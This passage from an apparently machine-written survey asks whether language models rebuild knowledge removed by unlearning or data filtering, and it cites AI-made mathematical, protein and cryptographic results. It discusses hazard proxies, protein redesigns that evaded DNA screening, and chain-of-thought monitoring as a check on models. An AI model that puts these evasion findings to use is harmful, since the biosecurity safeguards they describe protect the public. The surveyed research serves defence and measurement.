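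*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Wei and colleagues, explains mathematically how a model can appear to have forgotten something that it still represents. The analysis treats a model as two parts, one that builds internal representations of the text and one that turns those representations into words. Unlearning can make the second part ignore information that the first part still carries. A test of the model's answers would then find very little of that information.

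### Unlearning what a model writes while reasoning

Models that reason in writing can reveal forgotten information before they reach an answer. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore sets them the stricter goal that they should neither reveal the information nor reconstruct it in their chain of thought.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two reasoning models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models' scores on WMDP fell from 62% and 76% to about 31%, not far above chance. But another model judged that their written reasoning still leaked information in 19.7% of cases for the smaller model and 31.2% for the larger. Reasoning counted as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed towards the right one. Some of these leaks may have come from general knowledge, since a model can rule out a wrong option without having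 stored the right one.

Making the models skip their reasoning barely helped. The researchers then extended RMU to disturb the model's internal activity on its own reasoning about the forget set, as well as on the original text. Leaks fell to about 1% in both models, but the smaller one scored zero on all three tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers also held the model's internal activity steady on worked solutions to mathematical problems. The smaller model's average reasoning score was then 52.6%, compared with 52.7% before unlearning, and the larger model's was 63.0%, down from 65.7%. Leaks stayed low, at 1.0% and 0.0%.

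A method can therefore stop a model from reasoning in writing about one subject while largely preserving its reasoning elsewhere. This comes closer to blocking a chosen inference than removing premises does, but it may only suppress the information. The researchers did not test whether attacks or further training would bring it back.

*ShadowBench* (2026) reports a similar gap between answers and reasoning in an experiment on unlearning Elon Musk. After one pass through the forget set, the model's answers shared few words with the correct ones, so by that measure it had forgotten him. But when it reasoned about indirect questions, it kept naming Musk until unlearning had badly damaged the model as a whole.

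To test whether writing the name mattered, the researchers gave a Qwen3 model 50 questions it had already answered correctly and told it not to mention the name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Writing the name seems to have been a useful step for many of the questions, although the unusual instruction might also have disrupted the model's reasoning.

Leaks in written reasoning do not always show that a model has stored the knowledge. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, trained a reasoning model on biographies of 60 invented authors, including a distinctive phrase for each. They trained it to repeat the biography in its reasoning, then applied unlearning only to the final answers. After unlearning, when given the start of each phrase, the model completed it in 60% of its answers, down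 from 100%, but the full phrase still appeared in its reasoning 83% of the time.

The model may still store the phrases, with unlearning only hiding them, or it may be repeating a pattern of reasoning that unlearning did not change. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence, without changing any parameters, and the rate in the answers fell from 60% to 37%. When they repeated the whole experiment with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the rate to 100%. They conclude that a gap between reasoning and answers neither proves nor rules out that the parameters still hold the information.

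In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason about whether a question falls within a forbidden subject and, if it does, to refuse and explain why. They wanted to avoid a failure they had seen with an earlier method, where a model could no longer answer a question in English but still gave the information in Spanish. Their training also makes the model less likely to produce the forbidden text, so it may remove some knowledge. But the refusals only suppress knowledge, and the model has to keep some understanding of the subject to recognise which questions to refuse.

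## Models trained without hazardous material

After unlearning, it can be hard to tell whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge or only stopped producing it. Models trained on filtered data are easier to interpret because they never learned the removed material, so they can't be suppressing it. Researchers train two models in the same way, one on all the data and one without the hazardous material, and compare their scores on a hazard proxy. For knowledge close to real dangers, this comparison is the nearest thing to a direct test of how much a model can work out for itself.

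Models trained on filtered data lack much of the targeted knowledge, and in the studies that varied model size, filtering reduced that knowledge more in larger models. This counts against the strong version of the recombination argument, in which a capable model infers whatever its developer left out of the training data. But these models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the tests gave them little room to reason in writing.

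### What the comparison measures

Suppose an unfiltered model gets 43% of a set of four-option questions right, a filtered model gets 35%, and random guessing would get 25%. The 8-point gap between the models estimates how much depended on the removed data. The filtered model's remaining 10 points above chance must have another source. It may have generalised from the rest of the data, for example by recombining facts it learned there. It may also have learned from leakage, or guessed well because the wording of some questions gives the answer away. Only generalisation supports the argument that models can rebuild what developers remove, so researchers have to rule out leakage and guessable wording first.

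The comparison resembles the test for counterfactual memorisation, except that researchers leave a whole subject out of the training data instead of one document. This means it can also measure how much a model depends on facts that appear in many documents.

A large gap in score between the filtered and unfiltered models doesn't prove that the unfiltered model had memorised the answers. The removed documents may have stated the answers, or they may have supplied premises and methods that the model used to work them out. Filters also remove harmless text, which may lower the filtered model's score too. Hazardous text that the filter misses makes the gap smaller than it would be with a perfect filter.

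### Removing biology from a small model

O'Brien and colleagues made the most detailed public comparison on a hazard proxy. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on unfiltered data and on several filtered versions, using the same number of tokens for each. The strong filter removed every document flagged by a keyword list. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but for the last 50 billion tokens, which included more scientific and instructional text, it used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents. This reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.

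Guessing would score 25% on each of these tests:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions only | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 45% | 43% | 45% |

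Filtering lowered every score on the hazard proxy but had little effect on general knowledge. On average across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%. Two other combinations of the filters gave similar results.

### Guessable questions

The full benchmark score overstates the filtered models' knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, which is a higher score than either filtered model's.

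To find the guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the four answer options without the question. Each model picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. One of the models has a training cutoff earlier than WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have learned the answers from the benchmark.

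Setting those 405 questions aside doesn't eliminate guessing. Going by the published figures, the best of the three models would still get about a third of the remaining questions right from the options alone, which is close to what the filtered models scored when they could see the questions. The comparison is rough, because that model is about ten times larger and had learned plenty of biology. Even so, good guessing could account for much of the filtered models' remaining accuracy.

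The researchers also used a test that doesn't let a model compare the options. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, then counted the most probable one as its choice. On this test, the strongly filtered model scored at chance and the weakly filtered one just above it. The unfiltered model also scored lower than it did when it could compare the options, so the test may miss some weakly held knowledge.

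Filtering might instead have lowered the scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the models with too little training on the format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on almost 100,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. Both models' scores rose by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points.

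In another experiment, the researchers wrote false versions of the hazard-proxy papers and trained filtered models on them, hoping to lower the scores further, but the scores often rose. False statements shouldn't teach a model correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. Scoring a few points above chance on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a filtered model has deduced anything.

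### When the prompt supplies what is missing

To test whether filtered models could use knowledge reintroduced in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the WMDP collection and had another AI model write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model.

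This mostly tests reading, because the abstract contains the answer. A test of recombination would give the model only some of the premises and leave it to find the rest. Still, the result does show that the filtered models kept enough vocabulary and general biology to understand a technical passage on the removed subject, and a model would need both to put an answer together.

The researchers could stop filtered models from using hazardous information in a prompt by adding circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two methods cover different weaknesses.

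O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that has to look up hazardous information may give its user little extra help, because the user could run the same search. This is reasonable for a single fact on a single page, but less convincing when the model can find many sources, judge which ones matter and connect them, since a novice may be unable to do that.

Further training on the removed material can restore a filtered model's lost abilities, but this is re-teaching, not recombination.

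### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar comparison on a wider range of hazards in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained pairs of models from scratch. At a model size they describe only as medium, filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. It caused no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose.

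The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of the advantage over chance on the full set of biology questions, 47% without the guessable questions, and all of it when they scored each answer separately.

About two-thirds of the Anthropic model's small advantage over chance remained after filtering. That doesn't mean the model rebuilt two-thirds of the missing knowledge. The researchers chose a threshold that spared ordinary science, so the filter may have left many relevant documents in the training data. The researchers also don't report separate results for guessable questions.

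One of their classifiers did best at sorting test documents written by an AI model. But when they added it as a second check on the training data, filtering no longer lowered the WMDP score but raised it slightly. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

In his forum posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien calls Anthropic's results similar to those for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, but finds it hard to reconcile these positive results with negative ones from OpenAI. Outsiders have little evidence with which to settle such disagreements. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for a downloadable model, which mentions filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody outside the company can measure what the filtering achieved.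 Stella Biderman, who worked on the study with O'Brien, told Fortune that the large companies could do this research but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Few academic groups can afford it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their small models under a computing contract worth $476,000.

### How leakage can look like synthesis

Leakage can easily be mistaken for recombination. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on English documents, but with a suitable prompt it could produce some basic French. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) explains that some of those documents contained bits of French, such as quoted sentences. Someone who knew only that the documents were in English might conclude that the model had derived French from its general knowledge of language.

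A filter that selects English text by judging whole documents will keep a page that is nearly all English, including the few passages that aren't. Hazardous details can survive filtering in the same way when the rest of the document is harmless.

A strict filter lets less hazardous material through but also removes more harmless text. On a set of test documents, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of those with hazard-proxy knowledge, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Their main training set had about 410 million documents, so even a low miss rate could leave many such documents in it. The researchers took their examples of hazard-proxy text from scientific papers and rewrote some as lectures, exams and articles. Web pages vary much more, so the miss rate may be higher on the open web.

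Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of their training data at random, and found that even a slight increase in the error rate made filtering considerably less effective. When a filtered model outputs information that the filter was meant to remove, leakage is therefore a likely explanation, and researchers need to search the remaining data before concluding that the model deduced it.

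### Filtering single tokens

To remove hazardous scraps hidden in other documents, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their classifier used the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They either replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker or left them visible but didn't train the model to predict them.

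In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens damaged medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, but damaged knowledge of biology less. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size trained, a model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

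The factor of 7,000 probably overstates the loss of knowledge. The model had almost no practice at producing medical words, so it would predict medical text badly even if it had learned some of the facts. Exam questions are a fairer test, and the filtered models scored close to chance on those from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Their scores outside medicine and biology did not change noticeably.

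The models' longer answers provide better evidence about recombination. When asked common health questions, models trained with token filtering used medical words from the question but almost always used them wrongly. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another gave a coherent but false answer about dry lips, listing cancer and heart disease among the possible causes. These models had still learned some general biology and trained on plenty of ordinary text about the world, but they couldn't combine this material into correct medical answers. However, a model with 1.8 billion parameters reasons poorly, so this failure is little evidence of what a model that reasons much better could do.

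Rathi and Radford also examined the models' internals and found that filtered models could separate medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. This fits the idea that the filtered models recognised medicine mainly as unfamiliar material and had little understanding of its parts.

After being taught briefly to refuse medical questions, the model trained with blanked-out tokens refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing a noticeably larger share of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

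Filtering training data works less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to misuse. They suspect this is because using toxic language or complying with a harmful request requires no precise information. If so, a model can produce such behaviour from almost any mixture of ordinary text.

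### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the effect of unwanted documents that filters miss. They set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and delete it after training. Passages labelled "unwanted" change only the parameters in that part. For passages labelled "safe", they switch that part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Passages with no clear label can change any parameter.

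The researchers tested this method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The method should handle unlabelled Spanish text, because once the set-aside part of the network starts to learn Spanish, further Spanish text mostly changes that part. The researchers confirmed this by measuring how strongly text in each language changed each part of the network.

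The measure of leakage compares the model after deletion with models trained in the ordinary way. In one run, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%. Under this definition, an ordinary filter always has a leakage of 100%, because the model learns from every token that the filter misses.

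In the largest model in this test, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared their method with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The broad filter left the model worse at predicting biology text than the narrow one did. So the articles on related subjects helped the narrowly filtered model, either because they contained some biology or because the model could generalise from them.

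The new method reduced biology knowledge more than the broad filter did, even though the model had trained on all the neighbouring articles. This hints that much of the help from those articles came from leaked biology, which the set-aside part of the model then absorbed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because that part may also have absorbed general knowledge that is useful for biology. The method also slowed the learning of everything else by about 5% or 6%.

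These models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt. It also wouldn't stop a model from drawing conclusions from safe text.

### Larger models lose more

In the studies that tested the effect of scale, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. It should have shrunk if capable models could easily rebuild missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found this widening for medicine between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, with both token and document filtering.

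In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models that train on proteins instead of text. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. The researchers trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers scored how well the ranking matched laboratory measurements, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

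From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered models' score rose by 0.071, which is 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models.

The figure of 36% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, while the interval for other proteins is 96% to 103%. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and data. Most of the drop in score from filtering came from a single family of viruses, whose sequences the unfiltered models predicted especially well. At the largest model size, it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had lowered the score.

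Some of the 36% may be due to leakage, because this filter left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The rest presumably reflects patterns that hold for proteins in general, which is real generalisation.

The researchers also tried narrower filters that removed only some groups of viruses. Models with 650 million parameters did worse largely on the removed families alone. They had learned little from the remaining viral families that they could apply to the missing ones. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for efforts to control access to particular data.

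They also cite another 2026 study in which filtering became more effective as language models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The trend, which has therefore appeared in several settings, occurs because larger models learn more from the same data and so lose more when a developer removes it. At these sizes, that loss outweighed any improvement in their ability to work out the missing information.

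This is the best available evidence against the strong recombination claim, but the filtered protein models still improved on viral proteins as they grew. The gap widened because they improved more slowly than the unfiltered models. If a task becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a large enough filtered model might still reach that level, though at a larger size than an unfiltered one.

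Filtering may also work unusually well for protein sequences. They are the product of evolution, and much of what distinguishes one family from another has to be learned from examples rather than deduced from textbook knowledge.

The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of deliberately planted training examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of examples that leak through by accident, larger models with larger training sets will need more accurate filters to get the same protection.

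### Models that reason at length

These scaling results come from models that answer almost immediately or from tests of how well a model predicts text, neither of which gives a model much chance to work something out. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiments, models that reasoned in writing were much better at combining facts than models that answered immediately. A filtered model that still has the right premises could therefore do considerably better than it does on these tests.

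Reasoning helps unfiltered models too, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could narrow or widen. A filtered model that reasons well should catch up on answers that follow from common knowledge. It may fall further behind on answers that need specialised facts from the removed documents, because reasoning lets the unfiltered model do more with those facts. A single average score would not show this difference.

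Reasoning also makes multiple-choice tests harder to interpret. A model that reasons at length will eliminate wrong options more reliably, using general science and the wording of the question. Its score may rise well above chance even if it couldn't produce the answer without the options. Researchers who test filtered reasoning models will need open-ended questions.

Search tools also change the comparison, because a filtered model can use them to look up information that was removed from its training data. Filtering then protects mainly against answers that depend on information the model can't find or lacks the background to search for.

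Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even if capable models could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning. A filtered model would have to do this reasoning in its chain of thought, which gives a monitoring program more to detect. That advantage lasts only as long as models need to write their reasoning down.

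## Published cases of outputs that were not in the training data

Today's leading models are far larger than those in the filtering experiments, and the public evidence about them consists mostly of individual cases in which a system produced something nobody had written down.

The clearest cases come from mathematics, where AI models solved several famous open problems in late 2026. These cases show that frontier models can do more than repeat their training data. Cases from biology and cryptography show that new outputs can also have dangerous uses. But none of these cases shows how often a model would succeed at a dangerous task.

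### Answers to open problems

Outsiders can't search the leading models' training data, so they usually have difficulty proving that an output is new. This is much easier when the output solves an open problem, because specialists have spent years looking for the answer and would probably know if somebody had published it.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem by an internal version of its model Claude. The problem concerns infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which have well-defined lengths and angles. An operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed an operator of this kind that keeps no smaller part within itself.

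The website Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the proof for *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and three proof-checking programs accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not just the broader family of Banach spaces. This matters for novelty as well as correctness, because mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, and a proof that covered only those could have restated published work.

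Multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, with n rows takes about n³ operations by the usual method, and mathematicians wanted to know the lowest power of n that any method can reach. As Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, decades of work had brought the best known power down to about 2.371, and many researchers thought the true answer was 2. An OpenAI model proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25, an answer that a model able only to repeat its sources would have had no basis for giving. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, n³ is a trillion operations, n^2.371 is about 3 billion and n^2.25 is 1 billion.

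OpenAI published the faster method in October and the proof that no method can do better in November. Several mathematicians soon proved the October result in other ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains that result and gives an explicit algorithm. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked proof of the full result for *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), and two proof checkers accepted it.

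The November paper also contained a result that nobody had requested. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), the model needed an intermediate result about how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Two outside mathematicians later noticed that this solved a separate problem that had been open since the 1970s. If nobody at OpenAI had noticed the result, it probably did not come from a hint in the prompt.

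### Where the parts came from

Solving an open problem shows that an answer is new, but not how the model reached it. In some cases, experts in the field can identify the parts the answer combines.

One example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which predicts that certain zeros of a mathematical function all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic reports that Claude raised this figure to 67.2% by combining results from two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000. This is a recombined output because Claude reached an unpublished conclusion from published results.

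According to Anthropic, Claude made the published results work together by adding a step, in which it treated a whole space of functions at once. The model also did much of its work in writing, producing 31 million tokens over two sessions. This fits the experiments on joined facts, in which models usually did better when they could write out the steps.

The full Riemann hypothesis is that the figure is 100%. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of it found with Claude and released code for checking the proof by computer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. A model could hardly have copied a proof of that length from a source that no mathematician had noticed.

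In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher discusses an OpenAI proof that continues from the researcher's own paper, using techniques that specialists in other fields probably know collectively. OpenAI also supplied a document describing the model's reasoning, but the researcher found it opaque, with a leap of intuition at the decisive point. Even an expert with the proof and an account of the reasoning may be unable to tell whether the model recalled a key step or invented it.

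New results can also come from searching through possibilities. Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that had been open for more than 80 years. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* contrasts this result with proofs that combine ideas from different areas. The counterexample is simple, and the difficulty seems to have been finding it among an enormous number of candidates.

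*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* describes asking Claude, a couple of days later, what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. The post doesn't identify the version that answered, so it may not have been the one that made the discovery. Even so, a model can evidently lack a fact that it, or a closely related model, can work out. A model's answers to direct questions are therefore a poor test of what it could produce with more effort.

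In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and over whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for such work. If unpublished work reaches a model through a prompt or later training, the model's answer may depend on that work even if the answer is new to the public.

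The other proofs don't depend on how that dispute ends, but mathematics is unusually well suited to recombination because its definitions and earlier theorems are mostly public and a proof needs no new measurements. A dangerous technical task may depend on measured facts that a filter has removed from the training data, and the mathematical results don't show that a model could complete the task without them.

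### Designing proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models designing proteins through reasoning and code. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the shapes they fold into largely determine what they do.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five chosen targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates. A partner company tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. The number of successes per target ranged from 1 to 18, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the overall rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on a specialised design tool, but the two figures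 come from separate experiments.

In the second experiment, the model generated new sequences for existing antibodies. Of 182 designs that changed the binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound their target. In a further test with fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned versions could still bind. These rates are higher partly because the model was modifying proteins that already worked. Neither experiment shows that a general-purpose model can design a new protein from first idea to finished sequence without specialised help.

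Some designs worked in laboratory tests, but a working design could still resemble a known protein. According to oaoage, OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of its computer benchmarks. Researchers therefore also need to know what the model learned about proteins in training.

Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested this by giving models the beginnings of bacterial proteins and asking for the next amino acid. Tu used little-studied proteins because the training data could have included the sequences of famous ones in ordinary writing about them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could often predict the next amino acid, but not when Tu shuffled the sequence. GPT-6.2 showed no sign of the ability. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's designs came from a large store of memorised sequences, although GPT-6.2 may still have memorised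 some well-known proteins, including antibodies.

The Claude models also did well on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff. None of these proteins shared half or more of its sequence with any previously known protein. The models can't have memorised them, so they must have applied patterns learned from other proteins. Such generalisation has limits. When Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without certain viral families, the models learned little about those families from the remaining ones.

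Binding is also only an early step towards a useful protein. Later tests must show whether the protein binds only to its target, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe.

### Hazards that are on no list

Drug-design software is dual-use because it can design poisons as well as medicines. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, describes the best-known demonstration. The researchers used a program that normally proposes molecules for new medicines. When they had it look for toxic molecules instead, it proposed known chemical weapons agents and many unlisted molecules that it predicted would be toxic.

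The known agents are better evidence than the unlisted molecules that the program could generalise. They were not in its training data, so it couldn't have memorised them, and their toxicity is established. Related molecules may have been in the data, which would place the result between memorised and recombined. The unlisted molecules were new, but nobody made or tested them, and the researchers didn't assess whether anyone could make them. The exercise is also weak evidence about what a language model could do, because the program was a specialised chemistry tool.

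Safeguards that rely on lists of known hazards can miss unlisted ones. Companies that make DNA to order check each order for close resemblance to known dangerous sequences. But proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes and functions, so a redesigned protein may keep its function while its sequence looks less like the listed one. A data filter that searches for exact text has the same weakness.

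In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI software to redesign proteins of concern and found that screening programs couldn't reliably detect the new versions. They worked with screening providers on a fix before publishing, and the updated programs flagged, on average, about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

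That study was done entirely on computers, so "most likely to work" was a prediction. The designs were based on known proteins, so they were new variants rather than new kinds of hazard. The repair is encouraging because it caught most of the variants predicted most likely to work, without anyone having to list them. Such screening also works the same way whether a model memorised a sequence or designed it.

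Language models have produced new dual-use results in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that company researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on two algorithms that protect data. Neither attack affects any system in use. Specialists study such algorithms closely, so an attack that improves on the published ones is good evidence that the model did more than recall its training data, though the researchers worked alongside it.

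A high score on a cybersecurity benchmark is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for an earlier model. The flaws were already public, so the model may have remembered some of the attacks instead of working them all out. OpenAI notes the concern that exposure to past flaws may have affected such results.

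### Reports of real misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is one of the few public sources on what people who might cause harm get from a model, which researchers' demonstrations don't show. The September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies concern biological research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

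Anthropic banned the accounts involved in the biological cases because the work could have supported weapons development, although it could not determine whether the researchers meant harm (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse*, 2026). In one case, research on a dangerous pathogen could have helped scientists recognise natural threats or helped someone create a worse pathogen.

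ABC News doesn't say whether Claude's answers were memorised or worked out. To find out, Anthropic would have to trace the answers to its training data or run further tests on the model, even with full access to the conversations. Outsiders can't investigate because Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers and institutions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

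The model may also have helped without supplying any dangerous knowledge. A scientist might use Claude to write code, analyse results or summarise papers they already have. Such help could speed up a harmful project, and filtering the training data would do little to prevent it.

The report also can't show how common such cases are. In a passage quoted by WDBO, Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. The report necessarily leaves out misuse that the company failed to detect.

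### Successes without a success rate

The scientific cases have a similar selection problem. Failed attempts usually don't make the news, so a list of solved problems can't show how often models fail. Even the 10.9% success rate for OpenAI's proteins covers only the candidates that specialised software chose for testing, not everything the model designed.

The most impressive cases also come from subjects where a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model gets one attempt in 1,000 right. In 5,000 attempts, it would produce at least one correct answer about 99% of the time, and a checking program could identify it. Without the program, the user would have about five correct answers among 5,000 and no way to tell which they were. Errors can get through without such a check even at a leading company. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three unchecked manuscripts in October after a sign error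 came to light.

Checking a physical design means making the object and testing it. A person with OpenAI's 322 protein designs and no laboratory couldn't have picked out the 35 that worked. Someone trying to make a weapon would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and the tests might put them in danger. Better prediction software could reduce the number of tests, but a design that looks right on a computer would still need to be made and tested.

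## Tests that can tell stored knowledge from rebuilt knowledge

An answer alone rarely shows whether a model remembered it or worked it out, so researchers have designed tests in which the two should produce different results. Each test controls what the model could have stored, what it could deduce, or both.

The best-developed test for stored knowledge found in 2024 that most of the knowledge unlearning methods seemed to remove was still in the model's parameters. Tests of whether a model can rebuild something it has never seen are less advanced. Researchers have run some, but often on models so weak that a failure means little.

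### What each test predicts

| Test | If the model relies on stored answers | If the model rebuilds answers | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate which training documents influenced an answer | Documents that state the answer rank highest | Documents that teach the premises or a general method rank highest | Run on simple facts and school mathematics |
| Train one model with a subject and one without it | The second model can only guess | The second model still gets many answers right | Run on small models |
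| Unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain on some and test the rest | The rest come back | The rest stay lost | Run in 2024 |
| Unlearn a result and everything that leads to it, then ask for it | The model fails | The model derives the result from basic principles | Proposed in 2025 |
| Train only on text from before a certain date, then ask for later discoveries | The model fails | The model makes some of them | Run on small models with simple tasks |
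| Give an ordinary model problems from before and after its training cutoff | Scores drop after the cutoff | Scores hold up | Run, with mixed results |

The tests also differ in who can run them. Influence functions need the training data, and comparing filtered with unfiltered models requires training both from scratch. The unlearning tests need only a trained model whose parameters the researchers can change.

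### Facts that don't imply one another

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) make a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, such as the years of different events. They then retrain it on some of those facts and test it on the rest.

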